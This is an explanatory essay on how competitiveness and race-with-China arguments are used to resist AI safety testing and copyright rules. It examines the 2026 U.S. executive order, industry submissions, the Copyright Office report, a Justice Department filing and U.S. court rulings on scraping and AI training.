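# How Competitiveness Arguments Are Used to Resist AI Data and Safety Rules

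## What the competitiveness argument claims

The competitiveness argument is that a government should reject, weaken or delay a rule on artificial intelligence (AI) because the rule would put the country's firms behind foreign rivals. Companies and governments often make this argument, including in disputes over copyright, personal data and safety testing.

In May 2026, President Donald Trump called off an executive order hours before its signing ceremony. Under the order, AI developers could have shown the government their most capable models before release, so that officials could check them for national security risks. Trump explained that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

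### Four premises

The remark is brief, but it only justifies dropping the order if four things are true.

1. The rule imposes a real cost, in money, time or data.
2. Foreign rivals do not bear that cost.
3. The difference moves activity abroad or changes who leads.
4. That loss outweighs whatever the rule protects.

The premise that the shelved order would have held developers back has some support. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the idea of testing reasonable but told Binkley and O'Brien that slow reviews could greatly reduce innovation and speed. However, the scheme was voluntary, so developers who found the reviews too slow could have stayed out, at least on paper. Chinese developers presumably would not have submitted their models for an American security review. The other two premises are weaker. Trump did not estimate how much a review would shrink the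 lead, nor did he weigh that loss against the reason for the order, which was alarm among officials and banks at how well a new Anthropic model could find security holes in software.

The assumption that rivals escape the cost is less likely to hold for other rules. A law that applies to everyone who sells in a market binds foreign and domestic sellers alike. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the Brussels effect, a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, in which a global firm facing many regulatory regimes complies with the strictest and then lobbies other governments to adopt the same standard. The money it has spent on compliance becomes a barrier to competitors that have yet to spend it.

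### What the rules are, and what they cost

The size of the cost depends on the kind of rule. Disputes over data arise from how models are trained. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. For a language model, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Training normally requires copying the data first, and copyright law controls copying. Much of the data is scraped, meaning collected automatically from websites, which can also breach a site's terms of use and, where the material is about identifiable people, data protection law.

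Some countries permit the copying through a text and data mining (TDM) exception, which lets people copy works for automated analysis without the copyright owner's permission. The exception may include an opt-out, or rights reservation, which lets the owner exclude a work by declaring it off limits, for instance in a file that scraping software can read. The United States relies instead on fair use, a defence to copyright infringement that courts decide case by case by weighing four statutory factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Developers who rely on fair use get a firm answer only after somebody sues, whereas a clear exception settles the matter in advance. So a stricter copyright rule can mean that a developer has to pay licence fees or go without some data, and an unclear one creates legal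 risk.

Complying with safety rules mostly takes staff and time. Frontier safety laws require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo audits. Both Congress and American states can write these laws, and companies complain of a patchwork of state laws. Many want preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Google asked for preemption in March 2025. The same month, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the government that state rules could undermine both competitiveness and national security.

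### Race, relocation and access

People who make the argument predict different kinds of harm, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

The race claim is the version of the competitiveness argument that says regulation would help a rival state, usually China, gain a strategic lead. Senator Ted Cruz made it in 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". If a rule had this effect, the gap between the best American and Chinese models would close faster after the rule took effect, and the developers it covered would slow down. The claim would fail for that rule if those developers kept pace with developers it didn't cover, or if the gap was already closing at the same rate. The claim also assumes that the lead has lasting value, which no benchmark can check.

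The relocation claim is that firms, training or investment would move to a country with looser rules. OpenAI told the British government in April 2025 that companies choose where to train models partly by ease of compliance. Tech Nation, a network for British start-ups, reported a survey in which 43 per cent of founders were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. The survey measured intentions, which founders may not act on. Confirming the claim would require evidence that training runs, data centres or senior staff moved after a rule was introduced, and in larger numbers than from similar countries without it. The destination matters too, because firms also move for capital, talent and electricity. When Anthropic warned in 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas, it cited a shortage of energy.

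The access claim is that rules lead foreign firms to delay or withhold products, so local users lose out. This version of the argument is the easiest to check because release dates are public. It would be supported if a product launched on time elsewhere but late or never in the country with the rule, and the company could name the provision it could not meet. A same-day launch refutes the claim. But the company controls the date, so a delay can be a bargaining move, and a delay spent fixing the problem the rule targets is arguably a sign that the rule is working. Some threats combine versions of the argument. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if regulation there went too far, which could mean lost products, lost jobs or both.

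### Competition between firms is another matter

All three versions concern how a country's industry fares against foreign industry. Competition between firms within one market is a separate question. A country can do well on the first and badly on the second, since a company may lead the world precisely because no domestic firm can challenge it.

Courts usually deal with domestic competition. A judge applying fair use asks whether the copying harms the market for the original work. In a scraping dispute, the court may worry that a large website is shutting out a smaller firm that depends on its public pages. Neither inquiry is about whether China gets ahead, so a court may discuss competition at length without addressing the competitiveness argument.

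Large technology companies have argued for years that restraining them would help Chinese competitors or weaken national security. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, collected examples from fights over antitrust law, which restrains monopolies. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a photographer captured, included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 the trade group CCIA, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, attacked a set of antitrust bills on national security grounds. In an executive order that same year, President Joe Biden took the opposite view, that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home and abroad.

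### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes the fullest attack on the race claim. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race and can deal with the consequences after winning. Abiri accepts national security as a goal and asks whether deregulation serves it, whereas many critics say that there is no race or that cooperation would be better. He thinks the Regulation Sacrifice rests on three false assumptions.

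The durable lead assumption is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that. On one public leaderboard, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent in the thirteen months to February 2025. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives an example of how capabilities spread. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. The release alone showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

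A short lead can also support the competitiveness argument. If the follower is four months behind, a 90-day review uses up three quarters of the lead, so a defender of the argument can accept all of Abiri's figures and still conclude that the country cannot spare the 90 days. One answer, based on the o1 story, may be that if rivals learn from releases, delaying a release also delays the people copying it. That answer applies to reviews before release, but not to a rule that slows the research itself.

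The confusingly named low drag assumption is the belief that oversight causes significant delays, so removing it would make development noticeably faster. Abiri's evidence against it comes largely from finance, car emissions and drug approval. Some of it is weak, including a survey of investors about digital assets that he presents as evidence on AI regulation. He also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The evidence still supports his more modest conclusion that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one.

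The last assumption is net strategic benefit, that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment destroys. Abiri argues that adversaries obtain the same capabilities within months, while the dangers of misuse remain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list three further risks for a country that races: losing anyway, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI. These are all forecasts about events with no close precedent, and neither side can settle them with data.

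Abiri's assumptions cover the premises about cost, leadership and what the rule protects, but not the premise that rivals escape the cost. He does point out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023. The framework also fits safety law much better than copyright, because a novelist who objects to unpaid copying is not asking anyone to give up national security.

### The case for the argument

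In its strongest form, the competitiveness argument holds that a country acting alone can bear the whole cost of a rule without changing what AI is built worldwide, even if no rival is hostile. Suppose a country with a small share of the world's AI development requires an expensive safety test. Its developers slow down or leave, and the same models arrive from abroad with the same risks. Copyright rules can work the same way. If a developer trains its model in a permissive country and then sells it in a strict one, authors in the strict country may earn nothing, and the country also loses the investment.

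*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) offers some formal support for this. It models companies that work on the same AI system one after another, each choosing how much to invest in performance and in safety. If regulation sets the right minimum level of safety, every company can be better off because each can trust the others to meet it, but a minimum set too low can produce less safety than no rule at all. Regulating only one company loses part of the gain. The model covers firms in a supply chain, so applying it to rival countries is an analogy.

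The argument's strength depends on the size of the country. It is strong for the United Kingdom or Japan but much weaker for the United States, where so many of the leading developers work that an American rule does change much of what the world builds. American defenders therefore need a further claim, and they usually rely on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. This doctrine holds that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the leader's better systems will improve faster than the follower's, so the gap will widen and even a small lead will become impossible to overcome.

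Arbel and Tokson discuss self-improvement as one possible reason a lead might last. They doubt that it would compound for long, because returns tend to diminish and hardware and electricity run short. Rendall and colleagues find lasting self-improvement more plausible, and think its early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. If they are right, the race claim gets stronger, but so does the case for safety rules, because the dominance doctrine assumes that the winner can control what it has built.

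### Ó hÉigeartaigh and the rhetoric of the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes the picture of China on which the race claim depends. He states his thesis in the title of *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work.) *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of his co-authors, sets out the evidence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power either, though a serious state project to build AGI would require it.

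He and his co-authors also ask who gains from the story. According to Transformer, companies have invoked China to win defence contracts, oppose safety bills and loosen copyright. Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia each say that their policy is how America wins, though Anthropic wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and Nvidia wants looser ones. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses tied light regulation to American values and that senators then took up the theme. Ó hÉigeartaigh is more worried that the story could become self-fulfilling, since each side has a reason to speed up when the other does.

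The race claim can still be true even if the lobbyists making it have a motive, and the rivalry is not purely an American invention. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, treats the contest between the superpowers as real and barely controlled. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, finds it plausible that a leader could at some point lock in its advantage. His critique weakens the claim that China is racing towards AGI, and that any pause would therefore be fatal, much more than it weakens the ordinary observation that Chinese firms sell good models cheaply and would welcome slower competitors.

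### Why the predictions are hard to test

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June 2026, without a ceremony. Lennett (2026) found in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that it was nearly identical to the May draft, except that the government review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. Because the 90-day version never took effect, nobody can observe what it would have done. If the American lead holds, critics of the draft can credit the shorter review period, while its supporters can say that the lead was never in danger.

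Measuring the harm a rule does requires estimating what would have happened without it. If a government drops the rule, no one can observe what it would have done, so the prediction of harm can't be proven wrong. It is also unclear how much the argument contributed to the postponed signing of the AI executive order. Lennett describes an overnight pressure campaign by Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, while some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

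Forecasts about rules that do pass are hard to test for a different reason. Legislators have often scaled back the rules in response to the warnings, so a mild outcome does not refute a forecast about the original version. The more useful cases are those in which a legislature went ahead despite the warning, similar countries chose differently, or a size threshold exempted comparable developers. It also helps when a forecast includes something countable, such as how many of Tech Nation's founders would move their headquarters.

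## The US government and training on copyrighted works

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan, a programme for keeping the United States ahead in AI. OpenAI and Google both responded on 13 March, asking the government to protect their ability to train on copyrighted works without permission. About eighteen months later the Justice Department told a federal court in New York that such training is fair use, and that making developers pay would put American companies at a disadvantage.

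### OpenAI's and Google's submissions

Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI as its vice president of global affairs, argued that the race for AI is "effectively over" if Chinese developers have "unfettered access to data" and American companies lose fair use.

Lehane cited no sources in his section on copyright. He gave a concrete example for only one of the four premises that the competitiveness argument needs, the premise about who leads. He argued that DeepSeek's progress showed that the American lead was far from guaranteed. That was true, but DeepSeek caught up when no court had stopped OpenAI or its large American rivals from training on copyrighted text, so a loss of fair use didn't narrow the gap. At most, the example shows that a narrow lead leaves little room for a new burden.

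Lehane wrote that the European Union's opt-outs make access to data less predictable, particularly for small entrants, and that rigid copyright rules abroad are "repressing innovation and investment". He named no company harmed in this way. He had "little doubt" that Chinese developers would get all the data they wanted, because the Chinese state backs its critical industries. He was guessing about policy rather than describing what Chinese copyright law allows. He also argued that restricting American labs would do little for authors, since China would copy their works anyway. This is his best point, but an author would still benefit from being paid by OpenAI even if DeepSeek paid nothing.

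Lehane asked the government to keep "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American firms. He also asked it to monitor "ongoing litigation" and weigh in where important principles were at risk. OpenAI was a defendant in that litigation, since the New York Times had sued it in 2023.

Google made a milder argument in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's...* (2025). It called fair use and text and data mining exceptions critical to AI because they spare developers unpredictable and lengthy negotiations with data holders. It said the United States was in a global competition that policy would decide, but it did not predict that the country would lose because of copyright law, and the foreign threat it named under intellectual property was Chinese patents. It named electricity as the "core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure. It also asserted that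 the exceptions work without much effect on rights holders, which rights holders deny.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, answered a day later with its own claim about national leadership. In its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), the group urged the White House to respect the copyright laws that it credited with making America a global leader.

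### The Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress, gave the companies part of what they wanted in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It expected some AI training to qualify as fair use and some not to. Noncommercial research that doesn't reproduce the works would probably be fair use. Copying from pirate sites to produce content that competes with the originals probably would not be, if a licence was reasonably available. Many uses would fall between these two.

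The Office also wrote that analysis and research are the types of uses "critical to international competitiveness", and that a model deployed for them is unlikely to produce substitutes for the books or songs used to train it. If that is right, the uses that matter most for competitiveness are also the ones most likely to be fair, and the United States could require developers to pay for the others without falling behind. This distinction between uses works better for a specialized music generator than for ChatGPT, because developers of general-purpose models don't train a separate one for each use. The same model can analyse a contract for one customer and write a pop song for another, and its developer has copied the training data before either customer uses it.

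The Office saw a good deal of middle ground between fair use and no access at all, the two options Lehane had described. It found licensing most workable where a few owners, such as stock photography companies, record labels and national news outlets, control large catalogues. It was more doubtful about licensing product reviews, blog comments and other things people post without expecting payment, because finding the owners could cost more than the material is worth.

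The Office applied the same reasoning to the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Copying without a licence counts against fair use if the developer could have got one. If the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, there is no licensing market to harm, and the factor may favour the developer. The Office's approach would therefore mainly have made American developers negotiate with owners who are able to license their work, without shutting developers out of the open web.

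The Office wanted the government to leave the licensing market alone for now. If licensing failed for some type of work, the Office suggested extended collective licensing, in which an authorized organization licenses a whole category of works and individual owners can license separately. It advised against compulsory licensing, where the law sets the price and terms, because such a scheme is slow to build and hard to undo.

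The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had raised a different objection, telling the Office that treating training as infringement would hurt domestic competition by benefiting the largest technology companies, which can afford to pay. The Office replied that licensing is always easier for those with more money, that small developers also have to buy computing power, and that antitrust law is better suited to the problem.

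The Copyright Office released the report one day after the administration fired Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden and one day before it reportedly fired the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use Amid Major Leadership Shakeup* (2025). The timing doesn't prove that Perlmutter was fired because of the report, but the administration soon made clear that it disagreed with her about paying for training data.

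### Trump's remarks and the advice to Congress

President Trump launched the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In his launch speech, he said that nobody could run a successful AI programme while paying for "every single article, book, or anything else" a model had learned from. He called paying "not doable" and said "China's not doing it". The plan itself did not discuss copyright, as the music industry news service Complete Music Update (2025) pointed out, so the Publishers Weekly headline *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) fits the speech better than the plan.

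Trump made Lehane's argument in fewer words and with no more evidence. He also argued against the version of licensing that is easiest to dismiss, in which developers pay for every article and book. The Copyright Office had not proposed this, and had itself said that licensing might not work for many kinds of material.

Schliep (2025) reported in October, in *Tech-Backed Group Wants DOJ's Help In AI Copyright Cases*, that a group with funding from major technology companies had urged the Justice Department to intervene in court on the side of AI developers.

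In March 2026 the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations as part of a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, including the view that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". It encouraged Congress to consider a framework in which rights holders could license their works collectively, but suggested leaving judges to decide when, or whether, developers need a licence. Collective licensing is of limited use to authors if developers have no duty to use it. The White House also wanted federal protection against unauthorized digital replicas of people.

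### The Justice Department's statement of interest

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest with one of those judges, Sidney Stein, who is hearing the combined copyright suits against OpenAI in Manhattan. The plaintiffs include newspapers, book authors and publishers. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) described the statement as apparently the government's first filing in any of the AI training cases. The case was heading into summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide without a trial (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld blog, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, 2026). According to *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026), by the copyright scholar Matthew Sag, the government uses such statements sparingly and doesn't need the court's permission to file one, but Stein is free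 to ignore it.

The full text is in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The department spent the first four pages on the national interest. It quoted Trump's 2025 order on American "global AI dominance" and the order of 2 June 2026 that he had earlier shelved. It then cited the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and warned in 2022 that failing to adopt AI could hinder national security. It argued that foreign adversaries want the same capabilities, so legal rules that make it much harder to build an AI industry in the United States "threaten national security" and help adversaries "who are not so encumbered".

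The 2022 warning was about whether the armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI, for instance to analyse intelligence or recommend targets. It did not address how developers get their text, so it supports only part of the argument. The rest depends on the assumption that requiring developers to pay for text would make American AI development much harder, which the department addressed in a footnote.

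There the department took "no position" on whether licensing was financially or logistically feasible. It wrote that paid licensing, whether or not it posed an "existential threat" to the American industry, would at least hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property law. It gave no source, fee estimate or example of a competitor.

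The government's lawyers made a much smaller claim than Lehane, who had said that losing fair use would end the AI race, or Trump, who had said that paying was impossible. They would not tell a judge either of those things. Their claim is easier to defend, because a company that owes a fee its rivals don't owe is worse off by the amount of the fee. It is also a weaker reason to act, since most taxes and labour laws also leave companies worse off than rivals that aren't subject to them.

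The argument about foreign competitors is also weak. A Chinese developer that trains in China is subject mainly to Chinese copyright law, so the useful comparison is with what that law requires. The Copyright Office had found that law to be unsettled. The department did not discuss Chinese law or mention China by name.

The department said more about competition inside the United States. Like Andreessen Horowitz, it warned that only the largest technology companies might have the capital to pay for licences, which would leave them with an oligopoly. It added that the fees would serve mainly as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". The worry about market power is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the national security argument, because the largest companies build most of America's frontier models. If they can afford the licences, the country could lose many start-ups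 and still keep its lead over China.

The factual evidence in the filing is mostly about how useful language models are. The department cited OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a conjecture in geometry, and an Anthropic page on protein design. It also pointed out that contributors to the New York Times use AI to edit their articles, and that an independent writer had used it to dispute the newspaper's coverage of data centres' water use. These examples help to show that the public gains from language models, but they have no bearing on whether licence fees would have prevented those gains or on what a foreign developer pays for its data.

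### The legal argument

The department's legal case is more careful and hardly depends on foreign competition. Courts judge fair use separately for each use of a work, so the department divided AI development into collecting works, training on them and answering users. It asked Stein to consider training on its own. During training, a developer copies articles so that the model can learn patterns in language, and the public never sees the copies. If the model later reproduces an article for a user, a court can judge that output separately.

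On the first factor, the purpose of the use, the department called training "exceedingly transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose and does not replace the original. A newspaper publishes an article to inform or entertain readers, while OpenAI copies it to build a tool. The department relied heavily on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the federal appeals court that reviews decisions from Stein's court allowed Google to scan whole books for a search engine that showed users only snippets. The department expected the nature of the works and the amount copied to matter less, but thought both probably favoured OpenAI.

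The department and the Copyright Office disagree about the market factor. The Office had endorsed a theory of market dilution, under which AI can harm authors by flooding the market with similar works even if it copies none of their sentences. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a California case, had reasoned the same way, and the department called his analysis "deeply flawed". It argued that only an output substantially similar to the original can replace it in the sense that copyright law recognizes, because nobody can own a genre. It told Stein that he owed no deference to the Office's view, and mentioned that Perlmutter was challenging her removal.

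The department illustrated its objection to the dilution theory with Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. Under the theory, it argued, she would have owed Hemingway damages each time she published something. The example shows well why learning from a writer should be free, but it leaves out the scale that worries the theory's supporters, since Didion could not have produced thousands of competing stories in an afternoon.

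The national interest enters the fair use test only through the market factor. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a dispute over copied software code, the Supreme Court said that judges may weigh the public benefits of copying under that factor, and asked whether those benefits relate to copyright's concern with creative work. Staying ahead of China is not obviously that kind of benefit. The department answered that creative benefits "often overlap with national security interests", since a language model can help officials draw inferences from facts in newspaper articles. The Copyright Office had looked at the same factor and found strong claims of public benefit on both sides, but nothing that would change the fair use balance.

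The department's analysis of the four factors does not mention foreign competitors. Stein could therefore accept or reject the legal argument without deciding whether licensing would slow American companies down, as the competitiveness argument claims.

The department itself gave him a reason to set the competitiveness argument aside. In criticizing the market dilution theory, it wrote that rewriting copyright principles for a new technology is "a policy question" for the people and their elected representatives. That reasoning could also apply to changing them to help American firms compete abroad. But the White House had already advised Congress not to legislate on when developers need a licence.

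### How far licensing can go

Rights holders dispute that paying for training data would be ruinous for AI developers. In comments to the Copyright Office, several pointed to commercial products trained on licensed or public domain material, including Adobe's Firefly image generator and Stability AI's music generator, Stable Audio. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns for licensed training, proposed that developers share revenue with rights holders instead of paying in advance, and said that small companies were already doing so. Revenue sharing would address much of the concern about start-ups. However, these examples come from images and music, where a few owners control large catalogues, and a frontier language model needs far more varied text. The Office made a similar point when it contrasted a model that writes simple jingles with one that competes on advanced reasoning tests.

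Sag broadly agrees with the Justice Department's legal argument but thinks it should have explained better why, in his view, licensing cannot work for training frontier models. He argues that collective licensing, which handles millions of rights for songs, won't scale to billions, and that the publicized deals cover a tiny fraction of the data these models need. If he is right, a general duty to license would come close to a ban, and the cost premise would be much stronger than the department's footnote made it. The warning about an oligopoly would be weaker, because nobody could sell the necessary licences, even to Google.

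Sag (2025), in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, had asked the White House to affirm broad copyright exceptions to maintain American leadership. But his legal argument that training is fair use does not depend on the United States having a rival. He has argued since 2009 that copying is generally fair when a machine processes a work without passing its expression on to the public, and courts had accepted similar reasoning for search engines and plagiarism detectors long before DeepSeek raised concerns about competition.

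Even if licensing fails for the web as a whole, it may work for the New York Times, the plaintiff the department focused on in its brief. The newspaper is a single owner with a large archive, and the Copyright Office had listed national news outlets among the easier sources to license.

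## US court rulings on scraping and AI training

US judges have decided several major disputes over scraping and AI training, and companies have told some of them that a loss would hold back AI. The argument that a loss would help foreign rivals has not won any of the leading cases. Ross Intelligence, a legal search start-up, made that argument repeatedly to an appeals court and lost. Anthropic and Meta mostly won on training, but for other reasons. The judge in Anthropic's case thought training was a new kind of use, and the judge in Meta's case thought the authors suing Meta had argued their case badly.

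### Scraping and "information monopolies"

hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles to tell employers which of their staff might be about to leave. In 2017 LinkedIn ordered it to stop, citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept LinkedIn from blocking it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the order in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court had told it to reconsider. It reasoned that the anti-hacking law probably doesn't cover pages that anybody can open without a password.

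A court has to consider the public interest before it grants a preliminary injunction. In doing so, the judges discussed domestic competition rather than national advantage. They wrote that letting LinkedIn decide who could use data that it did not own and showed publicly might create "information monopolies". They were worried about a monopoly held by LinkedIn, which was using the same data for its own products.

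hiQ's victory was short-lived. In late 2022 the trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, did better in two cases in 2024. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, Judge Edward Chen ruled that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint, partly because X was using contract and state law to build a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users. He repeated the Ninth Circuit's warning about information monopolies. Later that year he let X proceed with a narrower claim about the strain on its servers.

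Neither judge treated Bright Data's nationality as a reason to rule against it. A judge who cared about national advantage could have done so, because the scraper was foreign and both platforms were American. The rule they applied also does little to support the race claim, because if anyone may scrape public American web pages, Chinese developers may do so too, and the United States gains no lead.

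Later scraping rulings have been more technical. In January 2025 a judge in Delaware overturned a jury's verdict that Booking.com had violated the anti-hacking law by scraping Ryanair's site, because Ryanair had not proved the $5,000 loss the law requires. In December 2025 Stein, the judge in the OpenAI copyright suits, dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask scraping software to stay away. He reasoned that the file is a request and does not control access.

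### Where national interest fits in the fair use test

The four fair use factors leave little room for arguments about foreign competition. The first concerns the purpose of the copying. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), judges have asked whether the new use has a further purpose and whether the copier had a good reason to borrow. A developer could offer national security as its reason, but it would have to explain why it needed to copy the particular work. Competition with China does not affect the second factor, the nature of the work (a novel gets more protection than a table of facts), or the third, the amount copied.

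The Justice Department raised national security under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. The statute's list of factors is also open-ended, so a judge could in principle consider others. In the Ross appeal, for example, the judges asked whether the company's alleged bad faith should count.

The competitiveness argument might fit better after a judge has found infringement. The copyright owner can then ask for an injunction, and under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case that courts have extended to copyright, the judge must consider the public interest before granting one. A judge worried about American competitiveness in AI could deny the injunction and order the developer to pay damages instead, which would let it keep using its model.

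### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for copying their books. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He ruled that it was also fair use for Anthropic to scan millions of print books that it had bought, and throw away the paper copies. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, and he ruled that building a permanent library out of them was not fair use.

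Alsup admired the technology and dismissed the authors' fear of competition. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. He reasoned that copyright exists to encourage new works, an argument that does not depend on whether other countries have AI industries. He still did not excuse the piracy, because Anthropic could have bought the books.

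The ruling in *Bartz* would not cost developers much. They need to obtain books lawfully, but they do not need a licence to train on them. A foreign competitor that uses pirate copies saves the cost of buying and scanning second-hand books. That cost is a minor burden for a frontier developer and hardly affects who leads in AI.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same San Francisco court, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors whose books it had used to train its Llama models. He said he was not declaring such training lawful in general, and he thought that training without permission was illegal in many circumstances. The authors had presented almost no evidence that Llama would flood the market with competing books, and he thought authors with better evidence would often win.

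Meta had argued that barring developers from training on copyrighted text without paying would harm the public interest. Chhabria took Meta to be implying that a ruling against it would halt the technology's development, and called this "nonsense". He wrote that companies expected their models to earn billions or even trillions of dollars, and that if copyrighted works were as necessary as the companies said, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

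That argument is a good answer to Trump's claim, made a month later, that paying is impossible. It is less effective against the Justice Department's more modest claim about a competitive disadvantage, which even a company that can afford the fees would suffer. Chhabria also based his argument on the revenue that the largest developers expect, and a start-up may have no revenue.

### The Anthropic settlement

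After his ruling in *Bartz*, Alsup allowed the authors to sue over the pirated books on behalf of a large class of copyright owners. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and CCIA, then warned the Ninth Circuit that the class action threatened the whole AI industry and America's global competitiveness.

Anthropic settled in September 2025, before the appeals court could decide. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors the same month it settled, and it remains a leading developer.

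A very large payment would not necessarily cripple an American developer, but the trade groups were warning about a trial. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, which comes to $72 billion for 480,000 works. No jury would have been obliged to award anything like that, but Anthropic could not rule it out. This is one of the industry's better arguments, because statutory damages can make a lawsuit in the United States far more dangerous than the underlying rule, and a foreign developer that is never sued there avoids that danger.

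The settlement doesn't show what licences would cost, because Anthropic was paying for having downloaded pirated books, and Alsup had already ruled that it owed nothing for the training.

### How Ross trained its search engine

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is older than the chatbot cases and concerns a much simpler product. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which briefly summarize the points of law in a judicial opinion. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

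Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross to build a search engine that answered plain-English questions with passages from judicial opinions. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that Ross first tried to license Westlaw's content and that Thomson Reuters refused.

Ross then hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The software learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. The writers often turned a Westlaw headnote into the question, and the "great" answer was usually the passage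 Westlaw had linked to that headnote.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross shut down in January 2021, saying the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. So the case did the kind of harm that start-ups complain about, years before any court had decided whether Ross had broken the law. But the harm was to competition in the American legal research market, and no Chinese company stood to gain from either outcome.

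### The district court changes its mind

In 2023, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge temporarily sitting as the trial judge, left fair use to a jury, including the question of whether the public benefits from letting developers train AI on copyrighted material. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters without a trial. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes this as the first time an American court had reached a conclusion on fair use in AI training.

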